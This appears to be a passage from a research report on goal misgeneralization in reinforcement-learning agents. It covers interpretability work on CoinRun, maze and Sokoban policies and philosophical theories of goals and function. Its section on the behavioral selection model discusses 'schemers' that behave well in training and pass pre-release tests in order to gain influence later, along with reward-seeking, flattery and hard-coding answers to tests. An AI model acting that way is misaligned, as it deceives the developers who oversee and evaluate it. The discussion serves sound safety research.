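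For this network, the evidence favours account (e), on which several goals take turns, over the claim that the agent ignores the cheese. An agent that ignored the cheese would have no reason to turn off at a fork to get it, or to change course when someone edits the channels that track it. But the same results would fit a single goal that gives some weight to the corner and some to the cheese, with the cheese counting for less the further away it is. These experiments can't distinguish that from two goals, and I doubt the difference matters much.

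### Channels that mean "up"

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines the same network's last convolutional layer, just before the final layers turn its output into a move. Many of the channels there seem to represent only a direction. Channel 121 represents "up". In eight test layouts, its total activity was above 35 in the two where the path to the cheese led up, and below 11 in the other six.

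The study then looked at forks where this channel was highly active. When the cheese was in its training region, the agent went up in more than 99% of these mazes, and up almost always led to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in 95% of them, but up led to the cheese in only 39% and to the corner in the rest.

In 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up seldom helps, silencing the channel raised the agent's rate of finding the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel causes upward moves, but not what the moves are for, since reducing upward moves might help any agent in these mazes.

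Every agent that can move up needs something near its output that means "up", however much planning comes before it, so finding such a channel doesn't show that the agent has habits and not goals. That depends on what activates the channel. The way to a place in a maze often starts in some other direction, so an agent with only a habit of pressing up and right would get stuck. A channel that reliably gives the next step on the route to the cheese or the corner must reflect the layout of the maze. The study found channel 121 by comparing two mazes that differ by a single wall, which changes the correct move from up to right.

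None of this shows that the network computes the whole route. It might have learned many local rules about walls that together usually produce a sensible path. One way to check would be to move the decisive wall progressively further from the fork, without changing anything near the fork, and see up to what distance the channel remains accurate.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* proposes that many components each push for some move, and that the last layers add up the pushes. A reader of the study linked this to shard theory, the idea that an agent contains several motivational circuits activated by different situations. On this view, the goal of reaching the corner consists of enough components favouring the way there at the same time, rather than something stored in one place. This brings account (e) closer to account (f), on which there are only fixed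 responses. By Orseau and colleagues' standard, the better account is the one that gives the shorter description while still predicting well. The description "cheese or corner, depending on the distances" is very short and predicts 82% of the outcomes.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish, and looking ahead helps. Some networks become very good at this game even though their training, like that of the CoinRun policies, is model-free. These networks are recurrent, meaning they have a memory, and they run their layers several times before each move.

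Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether one of these networks plans anyway. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a given piece of information from a network's activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes that read the network's activity did far better than similar probes that read the raw board, so most of the computation behind these predictions had happened in the network rather than in the probes.

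The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seem to grow from both ends at once, and the network drops some that turn out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long route. They edited the network's activity to mark the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never step on, and the first step of the long route as one it would take, leaving the agent to find the rest. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. When they tried to redirect a box instead of the agent, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

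In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a network of the same design stores its plans in a form that can be read without a probe. In 59 of its channels, activity at a square means roughly that whatever is there will move in a particular direction. Clearing the memory of those channels reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. They also found that the network builds plans using some connections that extend a route one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route form.

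Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's preference for short routes comes from how its planning works. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so an observer who saw only its behaviour might conclude that it wants to save steps. But the activity that marks a route does not reflect the route's length, and they found nothing in the plan that represents a saved step as a gain. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the plan for it connects the box to the target before a longer one is complete. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

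They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning, and that its learned values differ harmlessly from the training reward. The first claim seems fair, since the network compares possible routes and selects one that reaches a target. But as far as anyone has tested, reaching a target is also what its designers wanted. Nobody has yet done the equivalent of moving the coin, which would be to train such a network with the targets always in one part of the board and then move them. The result could be unusually clear, because the starting points of the backward routes would show whether the network was aiming at the targets themselves or at the place where they used to be.

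### From representing to aiming

All of these studies move from "the network represents X" to "the agent acts on X", and some go on to "the agent aims at X". Each inference needs its own support.

Activity in a network shows that the network represents something only if it follows that thing when the thing is separated from whatever usually accompanies it. Activity in the cheese channels meets this condition. The coin feature looked convincing in ordinary CoinRun levels, but the coin was always at the end wall in those levels, so they couldn't show whether the feature tracked the coin or the wall.

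Showing that an agent acts on information in its network requires an intervention, because the network may carry information it doesn't use. Probes are prone to picking up such information. Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes for the agent's own moves had picked up channels that were only correlated with those moves. Edits based on the probes changed the agent's move as intended in 20.7% of attempts, compared with 53.2% for edits made directly to the network's channels.

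The 2020 CoinRun team met this standard for saws. They edited the network's weights to blind it to saws, and the share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. They did not report doing the same for coins, which would have been a good test of whether the policy uses coins for anything.

An agent can also act on something without aiming at it. The agent responds to saws by keeping away from them, and an agent might use a wall as a landmark with no interest in reaching it. An outcome that an agent aims at has to guide its moves, so the agent should change its steps when the outcome requires it and stop when the outcome comes about anyway.

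| What the network registers | Does the activity follow it when it moves? | Does editing the network change the agent's moves? | Does the agent steer towards it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saws in CoinRun | Yes | Yes | No, away from them |
| The coin in CoinRun | Doubtful away from the wall | No edit reported | Hardly |
| The end wall in CoinRun | Affects the critic's estimate | No edit reported | Reaches it, but doesn't stop |
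| Cheese in the maze | Yes | Yes, partly | Often |
| Routes to targets in Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To judge whether an agent is pursuing a goal, we also have to compare its actions with the network's representation of its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. Arghal and colleagues do this for a language-model agent by decoding its representation of a grid and scoring its moves against it.

The same approach would work for the two coin-seekers if their network had a channel like the ones that track cheese. In one agent, the channel would be active at the barrier, and in the other, just behind it. An experimenter could move the first agent's activity forward by one square. This would turn breaking the barrier from a side effect into a means, even though the agent would charge either way.

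### Objections to reading goals from internals

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be found inside a network, because different networks may implement the same goal in different ways, and one network may implement it in several ways at once. To illustrate the problem, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task the network had learned, but this classifier did no better than chance.

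This is a problem for building a general-purpose goal detector, but a smaller one for the maze and Sokoban studies, because those researchers examined a network's activity instead of its raw weights and tested their interpretations by intervening. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the same kind of route-building in four more networks trained with different random seeds.

The objection is stronger against negative results. If a network can pursue a goal in several ways, failing to find one of them proves little. Mini and colleagues know that their 11 channels are only part of the mechanism, so the network might still have pursued the cheese if all 11 had been removed. The same caution applies to the signs Trinh and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent did not represent the coin.

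Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the agent. A mouse may be searching for cheese while being aware only of a search for something yellow. Someone who wants to know what the search achieves therefore has to look at the mouse's surroundings. But Ward and colleagues' main definition of intention uses the agent's own model of the world. On that definition, "something yellow" may well be the better answer, though an observer who saw only mice and cheese would have no reason to think of it.

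An agent may not need to represent its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on real mice, which appear to represent their progress through a task rather than the goal. CoinRun's critic looks a little like this, since its estimate is highest near the end of the level. If the actor works in a similar way, a search for a representation of its destination would find nothing, because the network would represent only its progress.

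Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to how researchers identify mental states in language models. Researchers typically list the features of a belief, a desire or an intention, find an internal state with those features, and conclude that the model has the mental state. But one internal state can fit several descriptions. For example, people sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, and the difference shows only when the stakes change. Friedman and Duede don't think current probes are fine-grained enough to detect such differences. They see some value in studying internals, but want observations of behaviour in many settings to guide the work.

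In CoinRun, the coin feature looked like evidence of a coin goal until researchers moved the coin. The maze study has a similar ambiguity. Activity at one spot in a cheese channel could mean "the cheese is here" or "go here", and either way, we would expect the agent to go there. The subtraction experiment favours the first reading, but it is hard to be sure while the agent only ever moves toward cheese. An agent that sometimes had a reason to avoid cheese would make a better test, because the same information about the cheese's position would then lead it to approach in some cases and move away in others.

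But behaviour can mislead too. The Sokoban agent takes short routes, so an observer could watch it solve thousands of levels and remain convinced that it was trying to save steps.

Friedman and Duede raise a related problem about commitment, which many philosophers regard as part of having an intention. After a language model had selected a word to rhyme with, a rival word still influenced the line it wrote. This could mean that the model was never committed to its choice. Friedman and Duede reply that people who have made a plan often keep a backup in mind.

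The Sokoban network seems to commit more firmly to one route. When two routes are equally good, both are active at first, and within a few steps the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. Whether this amounts to commitment depends partly on what the network does when the chosen route becomes unavailable. Bush and colleagues tested their own agent in levels where walls appear and disappear during play, and found cases where it changed its plan in response.

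## Experiments that vary the training

The tests described so far examine a finished network to try to work out what it aims at. Researchers can also keep the test fixed, vary the training and see when the behaviour changes. Langosco and colleagues did this with a series of CoinRun agents. They varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly, then tested every agent on levels with randomly placed coins.

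Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agents far less likely to run past it, and larger shares reduced this further. If these runs used the paper's usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. The 2% share changed what the networks learned even though a policy that ignored every randomly placed coin would have lost at most 2% of its training reward, and less in practice, because it would have hit some of those coins by accident.

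The series shows that this kind of network can learn to recognize coins in odd places, because it learned to fetch them once a few training coins were out of place. Testing only the standard agent, which runs past such coins, would have left open whether it could. But the series doesn't show that the standard agent recognized the coins it passed. Like the random-coin test, it also doesn't distinguish "go right" from "reach the end wall". An experimenter could separate those two through training by putting the end wall on the left in some levels and keeping the coin beside it.

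Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. The agent mentioned earlier, which trained on coins in the rightmost 20% of the level, learned to collect them anywhere, whereas their standard agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. They placed coins at intervals of 10% of the level's length, so probably about two thirds of the training coins were short of the end, though none by more than a fifth of the level. In the other series, few coins were moved, but those could be far from the end, and this was also enough for the agent to learn to collect them.

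### Cheese near the corner

In the maze experiments, Langosco's group placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that the agents kept heading for the corner even when the cheese had not always been there in training.

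If the region is two squares wide and the cheese is equally likely to be on any square, the cheese is off the corner square in three quarters of the mazes. That is far more often than 2%, yet it changed the agents less, probably because following the proxy loses little reward in these mazes. An agent that heads for the corner and picks up any cheese nearby wastes a few steps and loses 0.1% of the reward for each, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and never turns back loses the whole reward.

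A better measure of separation is the reward that a proxy-seeker would lose, which is roughly how often the goals call for different behavior multiplied by the reward lost when they do. By that measure, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels may separate the goals more than placing the cheese randomly within a small region of the maze.

### Shields that never earned a reward

In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the training episodes. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when it meets a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the encounter destroys both the shield and the monster. The agent gets no points for picking up a shield.

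They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them for 200 steps. The agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to the 200-step group, and once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

Monsters are almost always still around during the first 25 steps, so an agent in short episodes hardly ever scores lower for collecting shields it will never need. The agents earned points for apples and never for shields, so the reward itself was not misleading. Training only lacked enough situations in which collecting surplus shields lowered the score.

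*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists some goals that would do about equally well in short episodes. The agent could collect shields and apples throughout, collect shields only while there are monsters, or collect exactly five shields and then switch to apples. The post's guess is that agents adopt the first because it is the simplest. This is roughly right, but agents trained on short episodes cut back on shields somewhat after the monsters had gone, so their behaviour falls between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters".

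The series also doesn't show why the agents wanted the extra shields. They may have come to value shields for their own sake, or they may have wanted only apples and safety but acted as though monsters were always around, collecting even useless shields for protection. Training on longer episodes would correct either the desire or the false belief, so the improvement at 100 steps doesn't show which one the agents trained on short episodes had.

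### Why a proxy can win

When training never separates two goals, reward can't favour either, and the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to have the advantage if it relies on features that are simpler or that the network learns more readily. They expect the same if the proxy is denser, meaning that it provides feedback more often. In Keys and Chests, for example, an agent can collect a key more often than it can open a chest.

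In its argument from density, the paper cites earlier work in which agents with limited experience often earned more true reward when trained on a proxy reward, but in CoinRun the agent received no reward for moving right. Density could still matter indirectly, because the actor learns from changes in the critic's estimate of future reward. If that estimate rises as the character approaches the end, training reinforces moving right long before the coin appears.

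The forum post explains the advantage of simplicity geometrically. A goal that needs fewer of the network's parameters leaves more of them free, so more possible networks have that goal and training is more likely to find one of them. With three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line. This argument is plausible, but the post's CoinRun example makes it look stronger than it is. The example compares "go to the end" with "pick up the coin and go to the end", and the second must be more complex because it contains the first. The designer's goal is just to get the coin, and whether a coin is harder to learn than a direction depends on the network.

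A reader of the post suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. Another of Shah's experiments shows why it might. An agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left. As it became competent, it chopped so many that most of its 256 copies of the environment lost all their trees. The agent learned this simple policy first, and learned to leave some trees standing only after a long period of almost no reward.

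### A model of what sticks

Brown and Young turned the idea of learning order into a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training alone. They describe an object by a list of features $\phi$, such as red and cross-shaped, and the agent by ten numbers $w$. A matrix $S$ captures how readily the network learns each feature and which features it confuses. The agent's value for an object is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. Training on a goal object raises that value to a ceiling, $1/\tau$, and changes the numbers to approximately

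$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi .$$

The numerator is the gap between the object's current value and the ceiling. Training has no further effect once that gap closes, even if the agent values the object for the wrong feature.

Suppose the ceiling is 1 and the network learns all features equally well without confusing them. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a black one.

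| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the second stage begins, the black cross is already worth 0.5 because of its shape, so black gets only a share of the remaining 0.5. After that stage, the agent would choose a red ring over a black ring, even though its most recent goal was black. Reversing the order of training would reverse that choice. Brown and Young saw the same effects in their trained agents: early values persisted, repeated features grew stronger, and existing values limited new ones.

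The model was fitted to 298 agents, some of which had trained with distractor objects in the maze. It has 57 parameters shared across all the agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. It did better than a version that used only the last stage. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to have a real but fairly small effect.

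The model may explain why a proxy outlasts the conditions that produced it. If "right" accounts for most of the value early in CoinRun training, the coin will gain little value until the agent starts losing reward because of misplaced coins. This is an extrapolation, since Brown and Young tested one type of network in small mazes, and their model adds up the features of objects, which do not include direction.

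### Rare levels and worst-case training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when training can leave a proxy in place. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible true reward on that level. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share after deployment.

Standard training aims to maximize average reward, but in practice it only gets within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. The paper proves that if total reward runs from 0 to 1 and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the true goal. This is because, in training, a proxy-seeker can avoid losing any reward on the ordinary levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$.

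The alternative is to train against the worst case. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between the best possible reward and what the policy gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

In this kind of training, an adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy learns to reduce it. If a proxy-seeker ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The paper proves that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its true reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every mix of the available levels. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level. The guarantee is weaker if the policy sees only part of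 the level, because even the best policy may then have some regret.

This guarantee concerns reward, so it rules out only proxies that would lower the policy's reward in some available level. The two coin-seekers in the barrier example could both pass if their different beliefs didn't lower either one's reward in any level.

The first theorem shows only that a proxy can survive, so the group also ran experiments in three grid environments. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests in which most levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

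With ordinary training on average reward, distinguishing levels had to make up about 10% of the training levels in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, but only about 1% with the dish. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In the corner maze, agents gradually found the cheese in more positions as the share of distinguishing levels increased, so an agent near the threshold has neither goal consistently.

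The group compared this with two existing methods that approximate worst-case training. One saves levels where the agent seems to have high regret and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to those levels to produce similar ones. In the corner maze, every version of these methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL was given each level's true maximum reward, it worked in all three environments at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000.

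Computing that maximum required a program that could solve every level, which is feasible for toy mazes but hardly for most real tasks. The practical version instead uses the agent's best score so far in each level. In the rare Keys and Chests levels, the agent seldom gets a high score by luck because there are so few chests. The method then underestimates how much better the agent could do, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

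The replay method also can't replay levels that never appear in training. If training had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them. The method assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, where designers may have thought about it least, but it doesn't require anyone to name the proxy in advance.

### Differences between networks

A training history can show what most networks trained a certain way will do, but a particular network may be an exception. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, only one agent in 512 preferred the gem to the line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set both their starting weights and the mazes they trained on.

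Averages can hide such exceptions. For each episode length in Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents and dropped the best and the worst before averaging. This steadies the comparison between lengths but removes the agents most likely to have learned something unusual. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training sequence.

An experimenter would need about 1,500 training runs without finding an odd goal to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 500 networks have one. Each of Langosco's agents took roughly 30 hours of graphics-processor time, so the runs would take about 45,000 hours for one version of a simple game. For most systems, the training history can at best supply the prior odds, and the particular network still needs testing.

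### Motives that training selects for

The recent essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies similar reasoning to language models. It predicts that a motive will gain influence if acting on it leads training to reinforce it. The essay combines this with priors, which cover everything else that makes some motives likelier than others, and compares the result to a Bayesian posterior. Because the priors also count, the model may not end up with the motive that training rewards most.

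A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three types of motive that could do equally well in training and can produce the same behaviour there. A "fitness-seeker" wants reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected. A "schemer" has some long-term goal and behaves well in training because reward is a means to gaining influence later. A "kludge" is a bundle of narrow proxies that happen to work in training, such as flattering the user.

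Selection doesn't distinguish between them, so the prediction depends on the priors, which conflict. Simplicity may favour one general motive over a bundle of special ones. The large number of possible long-term goals favours schemers, but a schemer also has to work out why reward is useful, and that extra reasoning may count against it. The essay gives no numbers for these considerations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the usual reasons for expecting reward-seekers, a simple goal and no unnecessary reasoning about means, also make other fitness-seeking motives plausible rivals.

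Testing selects among models too, as reward does, because developers test a model before they release it and may retrain it if they dislike the results. This selects more strongly against a model that openly chases reward in those tests than against a schemer, which has a reason to pass them.

The essay acknowledges that its selection model would be of little use if motives depend heavily on the path of training. For instance, an AI caught cheating a few times early on might never try a subtler cheat that would have earned reward. It would then matter which behaviours the AI had tried, and a list of those that would have earned reward leaves this out. The follow-up adds that an AI's own reflection, which the selection model also leaves out, may turn out to be the main source of its motives.

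A CoinRun experimenter can generate every training level again and count how often the coin was away from the wall. Nobody can do this for a language model trained on an enormous body of text and then put through several further stages of training. Even a complete record of the training might not show which of the rival attributions is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that a model may learn to predict what its evaluator would say rather than to be honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training.

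Bad behavior can also come from a false belief rather than a bad motive, as in account (d). Suppose a coding model loses reward when it refuses to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. The essay points out that training might make the model want to hard-code answers, or might make it believe that the developers want this. These two possibilities would lead to different behavior if the developers convinced the model that they didn't want hard-coded answers.

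## Whether selection history settles what a policy aims at

So far, this report has used training history as evidence of whether a finished network has a given goal. Some philosophers hold that a state of an animal's brain is about flies, or that a habit is for getting food, because its past effects explain why it is still there. If they are right, training also helps determine what a CoinRun policy aims at. Two policies that behave identically could then have different goals.

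### Functions from the past

These theories start from biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping is its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that something can have a function without being able to perform it. Theories of the mind must also allow for such failures, since beliefs can be false and desires can go unsatisfied. For CoinRun, this idea would allow a simple description of the policy that runs past the coin, namely that its function is to get the coin and it fails to do so.

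The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts learning from feedback, as well as evolution, as relevant history, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this to the training of language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that mutations in natural selection are random, while training adjusts a network's weights towards lower error. This difference matters little here, because in both cases a trait's effects help to explain why it persists.

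Fred Dretske, another philosopher, made learning central to his theory of action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the theory with a bird that pecks at things as it explores and finds that red pellets taste good. Learning connects a state of the bird's visual system to pecking, partly because that state correlates with red pellets. On Dretske's view, the state thereby comes to represent red pellets, and eating them becomes an action governed by thought.

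### How reinforcement learning could give rise to goals

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets them because it learned to output "panda" when it was in an internal state that correlates with pictures of pandas. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

AlexNet was trained with supervised learning, in which each picture comes with its correct label and the model's answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, each action helps determine the next situation, so an action that earns no reward now may be the only way to get a large one later.

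One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Suppose the action brings an immediate reward $R$ and leads to situation $s'$, where the best available action is $a'$. The algorithm then moves the old estimate in the direction of the error

$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

where $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If a coin is three jumps away, the estimate for the last jump rises first. On a later attempt, that higher estimate raises the one for the jump before it, and so on back to the start. The system ends up making the first jump because of what it eventually leads to.

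Butlin counts a system as an agent if it learned to produce some of its outputs through a process that is sensitive to their later effects and promotes a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes. A policy still counts after training ends, because the learning process still explains what it does. The CoinRun policy therefore counts as an agent.

It is less clear which goal the policy has. When Butlin turns from agency to goals, he explains a system's outputs only by their tendency to bring "greater reward over episodes of interaction with the environment". He names no outcome in the world, such as touching a coin. He also says that the account is meant to separate the standards that apply to agents from those that apply to, say, hearts, and not to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind or for an animal to act toward a goal rather than out of habit. A policy that runs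 past the coin does badly by the standards for agents, but that doesn't settle which goal it was pursuing, if any.

"Greater reward" is hard even to compare with "the coin" or "the right". Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that rewards get their meaning from the preferences between policies that they express, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. If the coin is always in the same place, ten points for touching it and ten points for reaching that place rank all policies the same way. On this reading, the two rewards express the same goal in the training levels and express different goals only when someone adds levels with the coin elsewhere.

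### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar tie. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which in its natural habitat is often a fly. A frog that snaps at a moving speck of dirt has made a mistake if the brain state that triggers the snap represents a fly, but not if that state represents something small, dark and moving.

Jerry Fodor argued that evolution can't settle whether a frog snaps at flies or at small, dark, moving things. If the two always coincided, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The coin and the right-hand end of the level coincided in the same way during training.

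The usual reply is that selection depends on causes as well as correlations. A heart's pumping and thumping always occurred together, but only the pumping kept animals alive. In CoinRun, touching the coin triggered the reward, and the wall next to it did not. So training history gives a reason to deny that the habit is for reaching the end wall, even though no training level separated the wall from the coin.

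But this reply doesn't rule out going right as the policy's aim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the frog got its food by snapping at small, dark, moving things, so "food" and "small, dark, moving things" both describe something that helped it. Likewise, the character got its coin by going right. Selection history alone is consistent with both descriptions, so a theory needs another rule for choosing between them.

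In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) looks for what explains why flicking out the tongue helps the frog when it does help. A dark speck or a shadow on the retina is not part of that explanation. She concedes that the right description stays vague, since the cause could be a fly, nutrition or particular protein molecules. In CoinRun, it would be similarly unclear whether the cause was the coin or the ten points it brought.

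In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) proposes reducing this vagueness by identifying a part's specific function with the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. The frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it catches an insect, even if the stomach then fails to digest it. By the same reasoning, the CoinRun policy has done its job when it touches the coin, even if the game fails to award the points. Moving right is a still more immediate effect, but Papineau would presumably treat it like catching specks of dirt, which does the frog no good.

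Karen Neander's theory gives the opposite result. She holds that selection can favour only a sensitivity that a system had. A frog's eye can't detect nutrition, so on her view its state represents something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Agar combines the two readings into "small, dark, moving food".

| Theory | What the frog's state represents | The same reasoning in CoinRun | Running past a moved coin |
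|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | A coin that way | Failure |
| Papineau | A flying insect | A coin that way | Failure |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Whatever the network responds to, perhaps a clear path to the right | Success, if the policy also aims at this |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | A coin at the right-hand end | Failure |
| Fodor's objection | History leaves it open | Coin or right-hand end | Open |

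The third row needs two further assumptions. The first is needed because Neander's theory is about what perceptual states represent, and a policy can respond to something without aiming at it, as when it avoids saws. The second is about the network's internals, because the result depends on whether the network responded to coins during training. Millikan's and Papineau's theories need only the reward and the training levels to give their results for CoinRun.

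Papineau traces the disagreement with Neander to an assumption, which he thinks is mistaken, that a trait in a healthy animal can't malfunction merely because its environment is unhelpful. The same assumption largely decides the CoinRun case. Moving the coin changes the level but breaks nothing in the network, which turns pixels into button presses exactly as before. Anyone who accepts the assumption will say that the policy aimed to move right and succeeded, while anyone who rejects it can say that the policy aimed for the coin and failed.

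### A red flag among the predators

A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski comes closer to goal misgeneralization than the frog does. In it, creatures called kimu live among predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation lets some kimu see red and makes them approach it. Each morning, these kimu climb a hill towards the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, so the mutation spreads.

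On the theories of Millikan and Papineau, the state that sends a kimu uphill represents the absence of snorf, because that is what made climbing useful. Pietroski thinks it represents red. Like the moved-coin experiment, his proposed test separates the two candidates, in this case by planting a red flag in the middle of a group of snorf. The kimu will walk straight up to the flag, where the snorf can harm it.

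Papineau replies that what the kimu's state represents depends on what else it does. If the kimu also used it to find apples or avoid blood, it might well represent red. If it only ever triggers this one way of avoiding predators, he sees nothing odd in saying that it represents safety. The CoinRun policy had only one task, so by this reasoning its states would be about coins. But someone who wants to know whether the kimu will join the snorf is better off thinking that they like red.

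Defenders of account (d), the coin-seeker with a false belief, can also use the historical theories to explain what that belief is. They can identify it with the state that triggers running right. Training kept that state because there was a coin in that direction, so on these theories it means "coin to the right", and it is false once the coin has moved.

This sets a rather low bar for having a belief. By the same argument, even the wall-following decision tree would have a false belief about its goal square whenever its rule led somewhere else, because training kept the rule for leading to that square. Papineau is more careful about attributing desires. He doubts that frogs have any, because separate visual channels control how they catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape threats, with no shared system in which beliefs serve desires. A defender of (d) would need to find something like that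 shared system in the CoinRun network.

### Goals as patterns in present behaviour

The rival view, dispositionalism, ignores a system's past. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, in discussing language-model agents, that a dispositionalist decides whether a system has beliefs and desires by checking whether all its behavioural dispositions together are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Dennett's approach, on which Orseau and colleagues based their comparison of agents and devices, is similar. The standard CoinRun policy's dispositions include running past coins and through the end wall, so "go right" is a better description than "get the coin".

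Millikan objects that this view can't explain why anyone should expect a pattern to continue. Suppose the ink marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. That is a reason to expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if someone drew it as a map. Similarly, she argues, a creature's few sensible actions support a prediction about its next one only because something designed the creature to act sensibly.

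In CoinRun, though, knowing what the training was for can mislead. An observer who knew only that coins earned the reward would wrongly expect the policy to turn back for a coin it had passed. Millikan's answer is that natural designs work only under conditions that were common enough in their history. In CoinRun, a coin beside the end wall was such a condition. But then the historical goal predicts very little once those conditions change, which is when a prediction would be most useful.

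Papineau defends the requirement of a selection history by comparing representation to watches. He argues that defining a watch as anything portable that shows the time, regardless of what made it, would gain nothing. People designed every actual watch to show the time, and nobody can work out what its parts do without considering what the designer meant them to do. He says the same is true of representation, and that dropping the requirement of a history would leave the same range of cases.

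Even if the historical and dispositional views attribute goals to the same policies, they might disagree about what those goals are. For example, they can agree that a CoinRun policy has a goal but disagree about whether that goal is the coin.

### Two identical networks

The best-known test of the historical view is Swampman, an exact copy of a living person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. He behaves just like the original but has no history of selection or learning, so on this view he has no beliefs or desires. Many people find that absurd, but Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about agency. In a more realistic case he discusses, engineers use supervised learning to train a system to copy the moves of a reinforcement learner. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its own training was not sensitive to the later effects of its moves.

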